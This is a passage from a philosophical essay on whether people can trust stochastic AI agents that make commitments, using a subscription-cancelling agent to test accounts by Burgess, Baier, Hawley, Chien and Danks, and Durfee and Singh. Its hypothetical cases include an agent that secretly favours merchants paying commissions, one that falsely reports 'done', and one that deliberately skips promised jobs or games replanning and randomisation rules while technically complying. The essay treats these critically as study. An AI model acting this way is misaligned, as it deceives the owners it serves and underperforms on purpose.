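Much of this view consists of choices about how to use words, such as treating trust as an expectation, dividing it into an assessment and a checking rate, and calling whatever is left over "risk". These choices may be helpful or unhelpful, but no observation could show that they are false. The equation can also fit almost any single case. For example, if an owner never checks an agent with an estimated keeping rate of 0.85, then on this view the owner has accepted a risk of 0.15.

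The square root is a substantive claim, and it rests on an analogy with mechanics. Burgess and Dunbar start from the standard derivation of kinetic energy,

$$dV=F\,dx=F\,v\,dt=v\,dp=m\,v\,dv=d\left(\tfrac12 mv^2\right)$$

and rename V trustworthiness and ½mv² attentiveness. In mechanics, the derivation works because force is the rate of change of momentum, and momentum is mass times velocity. Physicists can measure all of these. Nobody has measured the force or mass of trust, and Burgess and Dunbar say that the force isn't important for their purposes. They appeal to dimensional analysis, the method of checking that the units on both sides of an equation match. But if the units of ρ are arbitrary, dimensional analysis can't show that the deficit goes with v² and not with v or v³. The direction of the relationship isn't entirely stable either. In *Quantitative Promise Theory*, Burgess makes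 ½mv² proportional to trustworthiness itself, which taken literally would mean checking the most trustworthy agents most often.

The square also implies that checking twice as often takes four times the work. That seems wrong for an owner reading card statements, since 20 statements take about twice as long to read as 10. If the work were proportional to the number of checks, the same reasoning would make the checking rate proportional to the deficit. An owner who accepted no risk would then check an agent at 0.85 five times as often as one at 0.97, whereas the square-root formula gives 2.2 times.

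An experiment could distinguish the square-root rule from the proportional rule. Researchers could give people agents known to keep 99%, 96% and 84% of their commitments, hold the burden of a check and the harm from a missed failure constant, and count how often people check. If the participants accept no risk, their checking rates should be in the ratio 1:2:4 under the square-root rule and 1:4:16 under the proportional rule.

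Burgess and Dunbar offer less direct evidence. They studied groups of Wikipedia users editing the same page. Typically one person starts a page, others arrive to dispute or undo the changes, and after a while people drift away. Burgess and Dunbar think mistrust keeps the editors coming back, since people who trusted each other could leave the page alone. Their model predicts how often groups of each size occur. The predicted frequency first rises with the square root of a scaled group size, then falls exponentially. Burgess reports a fit to data from around 200,000 users. But a good fit to group sizes doesn't show how often someone will check an agent with a particular record, and editors may also return to a page because they care about the subject.

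Even the general claim that people check more when they trust less holds only if the stakes stay the same. *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust* discusses a case from Wanderer and Townsend in which parents watch their babysitter over a video link. The parents might think the chance of anything going wrong is one in 100,000 and still watch because it is their child, though the natural reaction is that they don't trust the babysitter. Burgess's formula has no separate term for what the parents stand to lose.

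### The predictable cheat

Suppose an agent cancels every subscription that costs less than $20 a month and never cancels a more expensive one, because the merchants who sell the expensive ones pay its developer a commission. After a few hundred promises, its owner can predict almost exactly what it will do. But few people would say they trusted it, even to cancel a $5 magazine subscription.

The expensive subscriptions are easy to account for on this view. The owner's estimate for them is close to 0, so the owner hardly trusts the agent with them, and being sure of the estimate doesn't make it any higher. The cheap subscriptions are more difficult. The owner's estimate for them is close to 1, which should amount to almost complete trust, yet the owner may insist that they are only relying on the agent.

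Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object to reducing trust to a probability. They argue that a single number is opaque, and that trust is a complex structure of beliefs and goals that requires the truster to have a theory of the other party's mind. Marsh recalls in *Can We See It?* that probability seemed a natural way to represent trust in computers, given Gambetta's definition, but doubts that trust is probabilistic at all.

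Burgess replies that the morality of trust is "something of a smokescreen for its pragmatic function". The owner estimates what the agent will do and adds a moral judgement about the intentions behind it. That judgement may be a good reason to blame the developer or to stop paying for the agent, but it doesn't change the odds that the agent will cancel the magazine. Burgess regards culpability as a human assessment that can be formalised only as a norm or in law.

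In *Quantitative Promise Theory*, though, Burgess does suggest a probabilistic test of honesty. A promise from an honest agent should make the promised event at least as likely as it would be without the promise:

$$P(\text{keep}\mid\text{promise})\ \ge\ P(\text{keep}\mid\text{no promise})$$

For a dishonest agent, the inequality may go the other way (≤). The test is sensible because it separates agents whose promises make a difference from those that would have done the same anyway. But an agent whose promises make no difference satisfies both inequalities, so it counts as both honest and dishonest. This is true of the agent with the commissions if it cancels all the cheap subscriptions and none of the expensive ones, whether or not it has promised to. An agent that keeps 2% of its promises would pass as honest if it would otherwise have done those things only 1% of the time. An honest agent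 could also fail the test if it saved its promises for the hardest cases.

An owner also can't apply the test if they know only that the agent kept 97 promises and broke three. They need to know how often it cancels subscriptions it hasn't promised to cancel. So if this is what the moral judgement amounts to, it is more than an attitude added to the estimate of how often the agent keeps its promises.

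Knowing why an agent cheats can also improve the estimate. An owner who learns about the commissions can predict that the agent will stop cancelling the magazine if its publisher starts paying one. The owner could not predict this from the agent's perfect record with cheap subscriptions. A defender of the probability view can reply that this information belongs in the estimate, since Furlong's description implies that the probability should already include every relevant belief. But the owner would then have to think about what the agent or its developer is trying to achieve, which is much of what Castelfranchi and Falcone were asking for.

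## The view that trust depends on the agent's values and motives

The agent that never cancels expensive subscriptions, because merchants pay its developer a commission, is a difficult case for anyone who equates trust with prediction. On the third view, the owner can rely on this agent because it is predictable, but can't trust it because it isn't acting for the owner. A harder case for this view is an agent that acts for its owner and intends to keep every promise, but still breaks three in a hundred.

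### Goodwill, betrayal and commitment

In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) describes trust as reliance on someone's goodwill, which differs from reliance on their habits. She gives the example of Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used him as a clock because his habits were so regular. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Reliance can also continue after trust has gone. Shoppers who no longer trust one another not to poison the food on the shelves may still rely on everyone's fear of the security guard. An owner who gives the commission-taking agent only $5 magazines to cancel is in a similar position, relying on the agent without trusting it.

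Baier's account makes it easier to trust a well-meaning agent that sometimes fails. She takes trusting someone to mean letting them look after something one cares about, which requires them to use discretion. For example, a child sent to post a letter who finds the mailbox sealed should bring the letter home instead of leaving it on the ledge. People can misuse discretion through incompetence, negligence or ill will, and Baier thinks a relationship of trust can't continue without some willingness to forgive. Three failures in a hundred therefore need not end the owner's trust, as long as the agent still has goodwill.

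Someone who abuses their discretion can pass the abuse off as an honest mistake. For this reason, Baier says we also trust people not to mislead us about how they used their discretion. Random failures make this kind of deception easier, because a deliberate failure looks like one of the three expected failures. An owner who accepts Baier's view should probably mind a false report of "done" more than the missed cancellation behind it.

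Richard Holton distinguishes trust from reliance by the attitude of the person who trusts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks trusting someone means treating them as responsible for their actions and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail. Karen Jones objects that people can fail by accident, and that betrayal is then the wrong thing to feel. A well-meaning agent's three failures look a lot like accidents. Holton could answer that being ready to feel betrayed doesn't mean feeling it every time, but the owner then needs some way to tell which failures deserve it. An owner could also have the same attitude to an agent that kept half its promises, so we learn little about the agent from the owner's attitude.

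Good intentions count for least in Katherine Hawley's account, which leaves out motives altogether. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes someone "terribly nice" who can't say no, takes on too much and misses deadlines, and another, equally nice, who overestimates his own skills. Neither is dishonest, but both are untrustworthy. In *How To Be Trustworthy*, a review of Hawley's book of the same name, Lewendon-Evans adds that a good promisor on this account has to judge which promises they will be able to keep. The agent may therefore have already made its mistake when it wrote "I will cancel it".

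On this account, an agent could become more trustworthy without completing any more cancellations. If its three failures all involved merchants that require a phone call, it could decline those three jobs and keep 97 promises out of 97. If the failures are random, it can't know which jobs to decline, so it must either break three promises or hedge all hundred. Hawley considers such hedging a vice too, and finds people who only ever offer to try to meet a deadline "incredibly annoying".

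Hawley's definition of distrust also fits stochastic agents badly. On this definition, to distrust someone is to believe they have a commitment but not rely on them to meet it. An owner who puts the renewal date in a calendar in case the agent fails is arguably not relying on the agent, and so distrusts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a similar case from Jason D'Cruz, in which a financier buys insurance that pays out if borrowers default. The financier thinks the borrowers are committed to repaying and doesn't rely on them to do it, but this hardly seems like distrust. A calendar entry that guards against a known 3% failure rate likewise seems prudent rather than distrustful.

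### Which variation matters

Chien and Danks adapt the motive-based view of trust to machines by talking about values. They hold that a trusted party must support the truster's values intentionally, so accidental benefits don't count. They conclude that if a system's values align with the user's for a given task, the system is trustworthy for that user regardless of any randomness in its behavior.

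They therefore need to separate variation that threatens this alignment from variation that doesn't, and they later define "stochastic" to do this. That definition covers outputs that, for a fixed input, vary "at or above the user-specific level of relevant description" or in ways beyond the user's knowledge.

A level of description is the amount of detail needed to tell a good result from a bad one, given the user's request and values. Suppose a user asks an image generator for a picture of a grilled cheese sandwich and doesn't care about the bread. If the bread changes from one picture to the next, the variation is below the user's level. A picture of a cold, uncooked sandwich differs at that level, because the user asked for a grilled one. A picture of a kitten between two slices of grilled cheese differs above it, because the idea of a sandwich has changed. The level depends on the user.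 A baker advertising sourdough would care about the bread, so the same generator would be stochastic for the baker.

The subscription agent's behaviour can vary in all these ways.

| What varies | Where the variation falls | Does it threaten trust? |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the cancellation email | Below the owner's level | No |
| Whether the agent sends the email | At the owner's level | Yes |
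| Whether the agent takes "cancel" to mean ending the subscription or pausing it | Above the owner's level | Yes |
| Whether the agent succeeds, depending on a telephone rule that the owner hasn't heard of | Beyond the owner's knowledge | Yes |

The part about levels can also be put in symbols. Let x be the owner's request, Y what the agent does on a particular run, and g(Y) a description of Y that mentions only what the owner cares about. The variation matters if some description d is possible but not certain:

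$$0<P\big(g(Y)=d\mid x\big)<1$$

A thousand differently worded emails can all be described as "sent". If the agent always sends one of them, that description has probability 1, and the owner can ignore the differences in wording. If it sends one on only 97% of runs, the probability is 0.97.

Varying the wording is harmless only if every version works. Suppose a gym rejects any email that lacks a membership number, and the agent includes the number on some runs and omits it on others. The agent's owner cares about the email's contents only because a rejection leads to a charge, so the owner has to know whether a variation will cause a rejection before dismissing it as mere wording.

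The part about knowledge is too broad if taken literally. An owner may not know the order in which the agent opens web pages, but has no reason to care. Chien and Danks's sandwich-making robot, which stops working in hot weather, is a better example, because its user presumably wants sandwiches in summer too. Once the user learns about the limit, the robot no longer counts as stochastic for that user, but it still makes no sandwiches in the heat. The same is true of an owner who learns about the commissions. The redefinition helps identify variation that can disrupt or conceal alignment, but someone still has to find out whether the agent's values are aligned with the owner's.

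### Finding out what an agent's values are

Chien and Danks propose "latent value modelling", which estimates values that can't be observed directly by examining the choices and outputs they influence. Their method uses a causal diagram with a user's side and a system's side. On the user's side, values shape the goal, the prompt and the way the user interprets the result. On the system's side, the prompt passes through guardrails (rules set by the developer or platform) and is combined with the developer's standing instructions. The AI model turns this adjusted prompt into an internal representation and processes it into an output, which may have to pass further guardrails. The training data also affects the result. People made choices at each of these points, so their values can enter at any of them.

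The subscription agent's developer, for instance, might have instructed it to consider any discount the merchant offers before cancelling. A platform rule might block forms that ask for a card number. The training data might include many emails from customers who changed their minds. A good model of the agent would show which of these caused each of the three failures. An instruction that favours merchants would give the owner a reason to distrust the agent, whereas an overcautious rule about card numbers might not.

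Chien and Danks describe two ways to estimate the values. An analyst can treat them as unknown variables and use statistical methods to find the most probable ones. This takes a lot of data, and people can interpret the variables only if they at least vaguely resemble human values. Alternatively, a developer can change one element at a time, such as the training data or the learning algorithm, and see how the outputs change. Small experiments may not generalise to everything people use a language model for, and differences in guardrails make models hard to compare.

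An ordinary owner cannot retrain a model, which takes a developer's resources, or use the statistical approach, which needs far more data than a hundred cancellations. Chien and Danks have not fitted their framework to a real system, and their diagram leaves out connections they know exist, such as the influence of social norms on guardrails.

The user's values are hard to identify too. People may be unaware of some of their values or unable to put them into words, and their values change. Chien and Danks expect that a system able to detect and respond to each user's values would need extensive and invasive data about that user. They suggest an easier alternative, which is to work out which values a given system supports in a given setting and then ask which users those values suit. For example, a developer might establish that its agent never cancels anything without a second confirmation,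 which would suit owners who would rather pay for an extra month than lose an account by mistake.

### Whether shared values are enough

Owners worry about an agent that shares their aim but sometimes fails to cancel, and few ever worried about the wording of its emails. Chien and Danks's definition correctly counts this variation as relevant, but an owner can't use it to decide whether three failures in a hundred are too many. Chien and Danks set no threshold for trust because they think people and cultures probably draw the line in different places.

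Their claim that alignment makes a system trustworthy regardless of stochasticity is also ambiguous. If an agent's values are its aims, they may be the same whether it fails three times or fifty. But nobody should trust an agent with their renewals if it botches half of them, however good its aims. If an agent's values are whatever values its behaviour supports attributing to it, then fifty failures are evidence of serious misalignment and three of slight misalignment. The owner then has to go back to counting failures, as on the view that trust is an estimate.

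Chien and Danks seem closer to the second reading. They infer from the picture with the kitten that the generator's values about what makes something a sandwich differ from the user's, though most people would say that the generator had made a mistake. Philosophers usually separate competence from willingness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia lists them as distinct conditions of trustworthiness. If they are distinct, good values can show that an agent is willing to keep its promises, but how often a willing agent keeps them depends mostly on its competence and on the world around it.

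Knowing an agent's values can still tell an owner things that the record cannot. Imagine a loyal agent that slips at random on 3% of all its promises. A disloyal agent slips just as often on cheap subscriptions and, because of the commissions, never cancels an expensive one. If the owner has only ever asked for cheap cancellations, the two agents' records will look alike, however long they get. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is disloyal. The probability that it will fail to cancel an expensive gym membership is then

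$$0.9\times0.03+0.1\times1=0.127$$

For a cheap magazine, the probability is still 0.03. Chien and Danks suggest that auditors could do a similar calculation on a larger scale, averaging the chance of failure over all the sets of values an agent might have. Evidence about the agent's values, such as the developer's contracts with merchants, could change the 10% figure before the owner trusts the agent with a gym membership. Experiments are needed to show how often real agents' failures follow incentives in this way.

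So far, values are one more source of evidence about how often the agent keeps its commitments. A defender of the third view would add that an owner has a grievance if the agent turns out to be disloyal, but not if a loyal agent slips, even if both agents' owners paid for the same number of unwanted renewals. People often have this difference in mind when they say they can no longer trust someone, and a probability of failure doesn't capture it.

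People also break promises at random and often remain trusted. Chien and Danks suggest several reasons. People's values usually change slowly, and people tend to signal when their priorities have shifted. Social norms and concern for reputation discourage inconsistency. People can also explain what went wrong, which helps repair trust. A developer could give an agent some of these features. If the agent told its owner two days before the renewal that it had not managed to cancel, it would still have broken its promise, but the owner could cancel and avoid the charge.

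### Whether an AI system can be trusted at all

An objector might say that this discussion is confused, because software has no goodwill or motives. If trust depends on either, the owner can rely on the agent but can't trust it.

Simion and Kelp (2023) reverse this argument in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*. People can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer may be yes or no, even if cars have no psychology. Simion and Kelp conclude that accounts based on goodwill are too human-centred. Hawley's account seems to adapt better, because a designer's intentions could supply the commitments. A system for diagnosing cancer is "committed" to finding tumours because its designers meant it to find them. But if the designers left the most ordinary tumours out of their plan, the system could miss them all and still meet its commitments. This objection is weaker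 in the case of the subscription agent, which makes its promises in words, so the owner doesn't have to infer them from its design.

Simion and Kelp propose instead that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations. On their view, an AI system's obligations come from its function, much as a heart ought to pump blood because that is what hearts are for. A stronger disposition makes the system more trustworthy, and the context determines how strong it must be for people to call the system trustworthy without qualification. As on Chien and Danks's account, an agent that keeps 97% of its commitments might therefore be trustworthy enough for one owner but not for another.

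These obligations apply only in normal conditions. Kelp and Simion's reply to their critics, *Trustworthy AI* (2024), gives the example of a satnav that nobody has installed in a car. It guides no one, but it violates no obligation. By the same reasoning, as on Müller's account, cancellations lost to a crashed website might not count against the subscription agent.

The account has trouble with systems whose function is bad for the people who use them. J. Adam Carter points out that YouTube's recommender could be perfectly disposed to keep people watching while it spread conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching. Likewise, if a developer built the subscription agent to protect merchants' income, the agent would be trustworthy at protecting that income. That doesn't help an owner who trusted it to cancel a gym membership. The owner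 will want to know whose purposes determine the agent's function.

Other philosophers think the owner's trust should go to the people behind the software. Fei Song, in *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), argues that AI is trustworthy only if the technology is reliable and the people and institutions around it are trustworthy. Song accepts that current AI can't be trusted in its own right, because it can't betray anyone. The proposal fits Baier's account, on which people can trust "artificial" persons such as firms and nations.

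Kelp and Simion think AI may be able to betray people. Drawing on a case of Hawley's much like the one about dinner, they argue that betrayal requires an expectation about what someone ought to do, not just about what they will do. Functions create norms for AI systems, so people can have this kind of expectation about AI too. If they are wrong and machines can't betray anyone, then Song's reasoning implies that everyone who claims to trust their car is mistaken, which Kelp and Simion count against that reasoning.

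They also object to placing trust in the network for two reasons. First, it is no more obvious that a network can betray someone than that an AI system can. Second, a network can treat a group of people unjustly even when everyone in it has goodwill and all its machines are reliable, so Song's conditions could imply that people should trust a network that is wronging them.

Even so, the owner can reasonably hold the developer responsible. The developer can refund the three charges, fix the fault and warn customers. If the developer knew about the 3% failure rate and still let the agent write "I will cancel it", the owner has a complaint against the developer, even if the agent had no motives. But a developer's good intentions don't guarantee a good agent. Chien and Danks note that even a deterministic system may not consistently reflect the values its developers intended. Song's proposal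 also requires the technology to be reliable, and the owner can't judge reliability from anyone's goodwill. An owner who trusts a conscientious developer still needs to know how often the agent keeps its promises, and can reasonably expect the developer to disclose this.

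## The view that a commitment should state its own probability

On the fourth view, an agent that can't guarantee results should state its probability of success in the promise itself. Suppose a developer knows that an agent misses three cancellations in a hundred. The developer could disclose this in a manual, and the agent could also promise, "I will act so that the subscription ends before it renews, with a probability of at least 0.95." The agent then promises only what it can deliver, and the owner knows how much backup to arrange.

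Edmund Durfee, Satinder Singh, Qi Zhang and colleagues have developed this view since 2015. The agents in their papers are planning programs that calculate what to do from an explicit model of their surroundings, which most agents built on language models don't have. (Satinder Singh is not related to Munindar Singh, who judges commitments by what happens in the world.)

### The definition

Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, define a probabilistic commitment as

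$$c=\langle \Phi,\,T,\,p\rangle$$

Φ is a set of target states, T is a deadline and p is the minimum probability of success that the agent promises. The agent's actual success rate may differ from p. In the subscription case, Φ contains every state in which the subscription has ended, T is the renewal date and p might be 0.95.

The agent may not know exactly what situation it is in, so it has a list of possible environments. Each is a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of every next state, and the agent's reward, for each action in each state. A policy π keeps the commitment if

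$$\Pr_\pi(S_T\in\Phi\mid S_0=s_0;\,k)\ \ge\ p\quad\text{for every environment } k \text{ on the list}$$

where s₀ is the starting state and S_T is the state at the deadline. The policy can take account of everything the agent has seen so far.

The word "every" makes this condition demanding. Suppose again that the agent always succeeds with the 97 merchants in 100 that accept online cancellations and always fails with the three that require a telephone call. If the agent can't find out which kind of merchant it is dealing with, it can't promise any probability above zero, because zero is its chance in the telephone environment. *Semantics and algorithms for trustworthy commitment achievement under model uncertainty* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) uses a weaker condition, which averages the agent's chance of success over the environments, weighting each by how likely it is. Under that condition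 the agent could promise 0.97. The average suits someone with a hundred subscriptions, but someone whose only subscription is with a telephone-only gym would be better off with the stricter condition, because the agent could not have made them a promise.

Both conditions depend on what is on the agent's list. An agent that has never come across telephone-only merchants might promise 0.99 in good faith and then fail with every one of them, without breaking any commitment under the current definition. Durfee and Singh avoid this problem by assuming that the agent's model is accurate. An owner could instead insist on measuring the promise against the real environment. The agent could then break a commitment without realising it, like Hawley's nice man who overestimates his skills.

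### Judging the policy instead of the outcome

An agent controls its actions but not their results. Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, conclude that a commitment should bind the agent's policy. An agent that follows a policy with a high enough chance of success has kept its commitment, even if it is unlucky and fails. If the subscription agent promised at least a 0.95 chance of success each time and its policy had a 0.97 chance, it kept all 100 promises, including the three after which the owner had to pay.

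*On the Trustworthy Fulfillment of Commitments* (2016), by the same authors, compares this to medicine. A doctor who followed proper standards of care may have deserved the patient's trust even if the patient doesn't recover. This resembles Müller's distinction between living up to a commitment and fulfilling it, with probabilities added.

*PROMOCA* (Günay, Liu and Zhang, 2016), a framework for checking whether agents comply with their commitments, takes the opposite view. If bad weather stops a merchant from delivering, the merchant has violated its commitment, though it can compensate the customer with a refund. In one of the paper's examples, a merchant has a 0.9 chance of delivering on time in bad weather. If the merchant had promised only that chance, then on Durfee and Singh's view one late parcel would not violate the commitment. The customer might still want a refund, but the promised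 probability would not provide for one.

The merchant could instead list the conditions on which its promise depends. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a factory's delivery date may depend on its suppliers, workers and shippers, and a customer can't see how any of them are doing. A single probability summarises all these conditions. Conditions can also make a promise worthless, as when an agent promises to do something unless a better option comes along. A low probability can make a promise nearly worthless too, since an agent that promises 0.1 needs to succeed only one time in ten. But the owner can see this from the number and turn the promise down, which is harder with a vague promise like "I'll see what I can do".

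An agent that promises a 95% chance of cancelling must choose a policy that makes that number true. It can't drop the job and revise the number to zero, as it could if it had only predicted 95%.

One outcome isn't enough to tell whether an agent acted in line with the probability it promised. Durfee and Singh note that in medical disputes an independent expert often reviews the doctor's decisions one by one, and they suggest that a certifying body could examine how an agent makes decisions. An owner who has only card statements would have to test the promised probability against a long record.

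### Earlier or more likely

Agents can often make success more likely by taking longer. In one of Durfee and Singh's examples, a robot opens a gate for a person by flicking a switch that works 70% of the time. If the robot has time for only one try, it can promise at most a 0.7 probability that the gate will open. With one more time step it can try twice, and the probability rises to 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

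In *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2021) show that every deadline has a maximum probability with which the agent can reach the target in time. The agent can find this maximum by planning only to reach the target by then, and it can promise any probability up to it. The person relying on the promise generally wants an earlier deadline and a higher probability, while the agent prefers the opposite because it leaves more freedom to pursue its other goals.

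A promise with a later deadline can be more useful than one with an earlier deadline if the agent is more likely to keep it. Durfee and Singh imagine an agent that can promise an analysis within two minutes with probability 0.95, or within one minute with probability 0.5. If it makes the faster promise, the person waiting starts doing the analysis as a backup, and so benefits less from the agent's help.

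For a fixed deadline, two parties who want the best total result can find it without trying every probability. On a graph of what the agent can earn against the probability it promises, the line slopes downwards and gets steeper at a series of kinks, because the agent gives up its least valuable alternatives first. The other party's line slopes upwards and also gets steeper, because a more reliable promise makes better plans worthwhile. Between neighbouring kinks in the agent's line, the sum of the two lines is straight or curves upwards, so its highest point is at one end. The parties therefore need to compare the totals only at the kinks and at the lowest and highest probabilities.

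A probability for a single deadline leaves out what happens at other times. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2023), in *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments*, give the example of someone at place 3 in a corridor numbered 0 to 9 who wants to reach either end quickly. A gate blocks the way to place 0, and an agent has promised to open it by step 6. Someone who assumes that the gate will stay shut until then walks six steps to the far end. If the agent opens it at step 2, walking the other way would have taken only three, so the cautious assumption adds three steps. The loss from this assumption can never exceed the difference between having the gate open throughout and having it shut throughout.

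The results are worse for promises to keep something as it is, such as a promise to keep a subscription running until the end of the month with a probability of at least 0.9. The subscriber doesn't know whether the 10% risk falls on the first day or the last. Zhang and colleagues prove that no comparable limit on the loss exists for such promises, and they suggest adding selected details to the promise. For example, the agent could also say how likely the subscription is to last through the first week.

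### Changing plans after the promise

Suppose an agent has time for two attempts at a cancellation, each with a 0.8 chance of success. It can promise a 0.95 chance of success, because its chance of succeeding at least once is 0.96. If the first attempt fails, its remaining chance is only 0.8, so a rule that required a 0.95 chance at every moment would make the promise impossible to keep. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example to show why agents can't always replan with the original probability.

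But the agent must still owe the owner something after the first attempt fails. In 2015, Durfee and Singh proposed that the agent could change its plan as long as the whole plan, judged from the moment of the promise, would have met the promised probability. Zhang and colleagues later found that a dishonest agent could exploit such a rule.

For instance, suppose an agent has promised a 0.5 chance of cancelling, and the merchant's website has a 50% chance of working. If the website is down, the agent can still cancel by a slower route. The agent plans to cancel only if the website is working. When it finds the website working, it switches to the opposite plan, which is to cancel only if the website is down, and so it does nothing. If it had found the website down, it would have kept its first plan and also done nothing. Either plan had a 50% chance of cancelling at the outset, but this agent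 never cancels.

The 2020 rule closes the loophole by requiring an agent that changes its plan to preserve the chance of success that its existing plan offers from its current state. Once the website turns out to be working, the agent's first plan is certain to succeed, so the agent has to cancel. In the example with two attempts, the agent must still give the owner a 0.8 chance of success after its first failure.

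### Failing on purpose within the promised probability

Even with this rule, an agent can fail deliberately and still comply. Suppose it succeeds 95% of the time when it makes a full effort, and it has promised only 0.9. It could decide at random to make no effort on a fraction q of its promises. It still complies as long as

$$(1-q)\times0.95\ \ge\ 0.9,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\ \le\ 1-\frac{0.9}{0.95}\approx0.053$$

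Out of 1,000 promises, the agent could ignore about 53, try but fail to keep about 47, and keep the other 900. More than half of its failures would be deliberate. The lower the promised probability, the more promises the agent could ignore.

| Promised probability | Largest share of promises the agent can ignore | Share of its failures that would then be deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% |
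| 0.90 | 5.3% | 53% |
| 0.80 | 15.8% | 79% |
| 0.50 | 47.4% | 95% |

Durfee and Singh intend agents to have some of this freedom. In another version of the gate example, the switch always works, but there is a 50% chance that the robot will find the route to it crowded. The robot would lose 5.01 points by pressing on through the crowd and 0.81 by turning back. It can therefore promise to open the gate with probability 0.5 and go only if the route is clear. The other 0.5 is the chance that the robot will later decide the job isn't worth doing. Before it knows about the crowd, the robot can even comply with the commitment by following a plan that picks at random between two directions, only one of which leads to the switch.

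In the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that a rational agent will never try harder than it promised, because effort uses resources. If they are right, an owner who accepts a promise of 0.9 from an agent capable of 0.95 should expect 0.9.

The freedom to abandon a commitment can be valuable. A surgeon who finds a more serious problem during an operation may have to abandon the planned procedure, and most patients would want the surgeon to do so. An owner who cares only about unwanted charges also has little reason to complain, since the agent promised 900 cancellations in 1,000 and delivered 900.

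But people usually take a stated chance to be about obstacles. If a plumber says there is a 90% chance of getting to a house on Tuesday, the customer imagines traffic or an earlier job running late. The customer would feel cheated to learn that the plumber had rolled a die and stayed at home. An agent could have worse reasons for giving up than a die roll. If a merchant offers its developer a commission on a random 5% of cancellations, the agent could stay within a stated 95% chance of success by failing on exactly those.

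An agent could leave itself no room to fail deliberately by promising the highest probability of success it can achieve. But it would have to know that probability precisely, and an honest agent unsure whether its success rate is 0.92 or 0.97 has good reason to promise only 0.9. The owner should be able to treat the difference between the promised and actual rates as a safety margin, not as permission for the agent to skip jobs.

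A further clause against deliberate failure therefore seems worthwhile whenever the owner cares about more than the total. A complete ban would stop the surgeon from responding to an emergency and, like the weaker version of the strict view, would rule out most agents built on language models. The agent could instead promise two numbers: a success rate of at least e when it tries, and a chance of at most q that it will give up, along with the acceptable reasons for doing so. Its overall chance of success is then at least

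$$e\,(1-q)$$

With e = 0.95 and q = 0.001, that is about 0.949. Card statements aren't enough to check the second number, but a log of the agent's actions will often show whether it ever opened the cancellation form.

### Promises to randomise

Sometimes the principal wants the agent to behave randomly. Suppose a company asks an agent to audit expense claims, choosing each one with probability one in five so that nobody can tell which claims it will check. If the agent promises to do this and then skips a particular claim, it has not broken its promise. If it had promised to audit every claim, the same behaviour would break its promise four times out of five.

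An agent can break the promise to randomise while auditing exactly the right number of claims. If it audits every fifth claim, employees can predict which claims it will audit and pad the others. It can also break the promise by redrawing when it doesn't like the result. If it tries to avoid the work of auditing by drawing again each time an audit comes up, and accepts the second result, it will audit only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of claims.

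Durfee and Singh's kind of commitment doesn't cover this case, because it sets only a minimum. An agent that audited everything would satisfy "at least 0.2", but it would do five times the work the company asked for. A promise to randomise needs an exact probability that holds whatever has happened before. If h is the history of earlier claims and audits, the agent's policy must satisfy

$$\pi(\text{audit}\mid h)=0.2\quad\text{for every } h$$

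An agent can also act randomly to do better while still keeping an ordinary promise. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that moves between two states, A and B, and promises with certainty to be in A at the end. It doesn't know in advance how much reward some of its actions will bring, and it wants to minimise its maximum regret, which is the most reward it could lose by not knowing which environment it is in. Every policy that achieves this involves some randomness, even though the agent can predict exactly which state each action will lead to. The randomness only affects what the agent does along the way, so it still keeps its promise every time.

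### Paying to withdraw

An agent could agree to pay a penalty if it withdraws, instead of stating how likely it is to fail. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, propose contracts that set a withdrawal penalty for each party. Either party can leave at any time, for any reason, by paying its penalty to the other. Raising the penalties makes the contract harder to leave, until it is almost binding.

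Such contracts can allow deals that a binding contract could not. In Sandholm and Lesser's main example, a buyer wants a task done and a seller can do it. The buyer may later find someone else to do it at a price between 0 and 100, averaging 50. The seller may later find other work that pays between 0 and 110, averaging 55. The seller won't accept a binding contract for less than 55, and the buyer won't pay more than 50, so they can't agree.

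Now suppose they set a price of 52.5 and let the buyer withdraw for 30 and the seller for 20. The buyer will leave if it finds a price below 22.5, which has a 22.5% chance of happening. The seller, who must decide first, compares leaving for an offer of x with staying:

$$x-20\ >\ 0.225\,(x+30)+0.775\times52.5$$

The right-hand side allows for the chance that the buyer will leave, in which case the seller collects 30 and can still take the other offer. The seller leaves only if x is above about 87. On average, the buyer now pays about 45.8 instead of 50, and the seller receives about 61.7 instead of 55. Both do better, even though the contract survives only about 61% of the time.

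An offer of 80 would leave the seller with 60 after the penalty, which is more than the contract price. The seller stays anyway, hoping that the buyer will withdraw and pay the penalty instead. Sandholm and Lesser show that both parties can keep a contract that each would have been better off leaving.

Under a contract like this, an agent that withdraws and pays has not broken its commitment, because both sides agreed in advance to allow it. The owner also doesn't need to find out why the agent failed. If the subscription agent's developer refunded every unwanted charge, it would matter much less whether the agent had tried. But a penalty helps only if it covers the harm and someone can pay it. A refund of the monthly fee wouldn't help much if the charge had made the owner's rent payment bounce.

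Durfee and Singh object that the other party can't tell from a penalty how likely a withdrawal is. In Sandholm and Lesser's model, the buyer and seller can work this out because each is assumed to know the range of the other's possible offers. An owner who knows nothing about an agent's other goals can't do the same calculation. Penalties also give self-interested agents a reason to perform, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume a cooperative agent that needs to know what counts as performing. An agent could state both a probability, so that the owner can plan, and a penalty, so that the owner gets some compensation if the plan fails.

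### Whether the agent may say "I will"

People rarely attach probabilities to their promises. If an agent expects to succeed nine times in ten, simply saying "I will cancel it" might seem dishonest.

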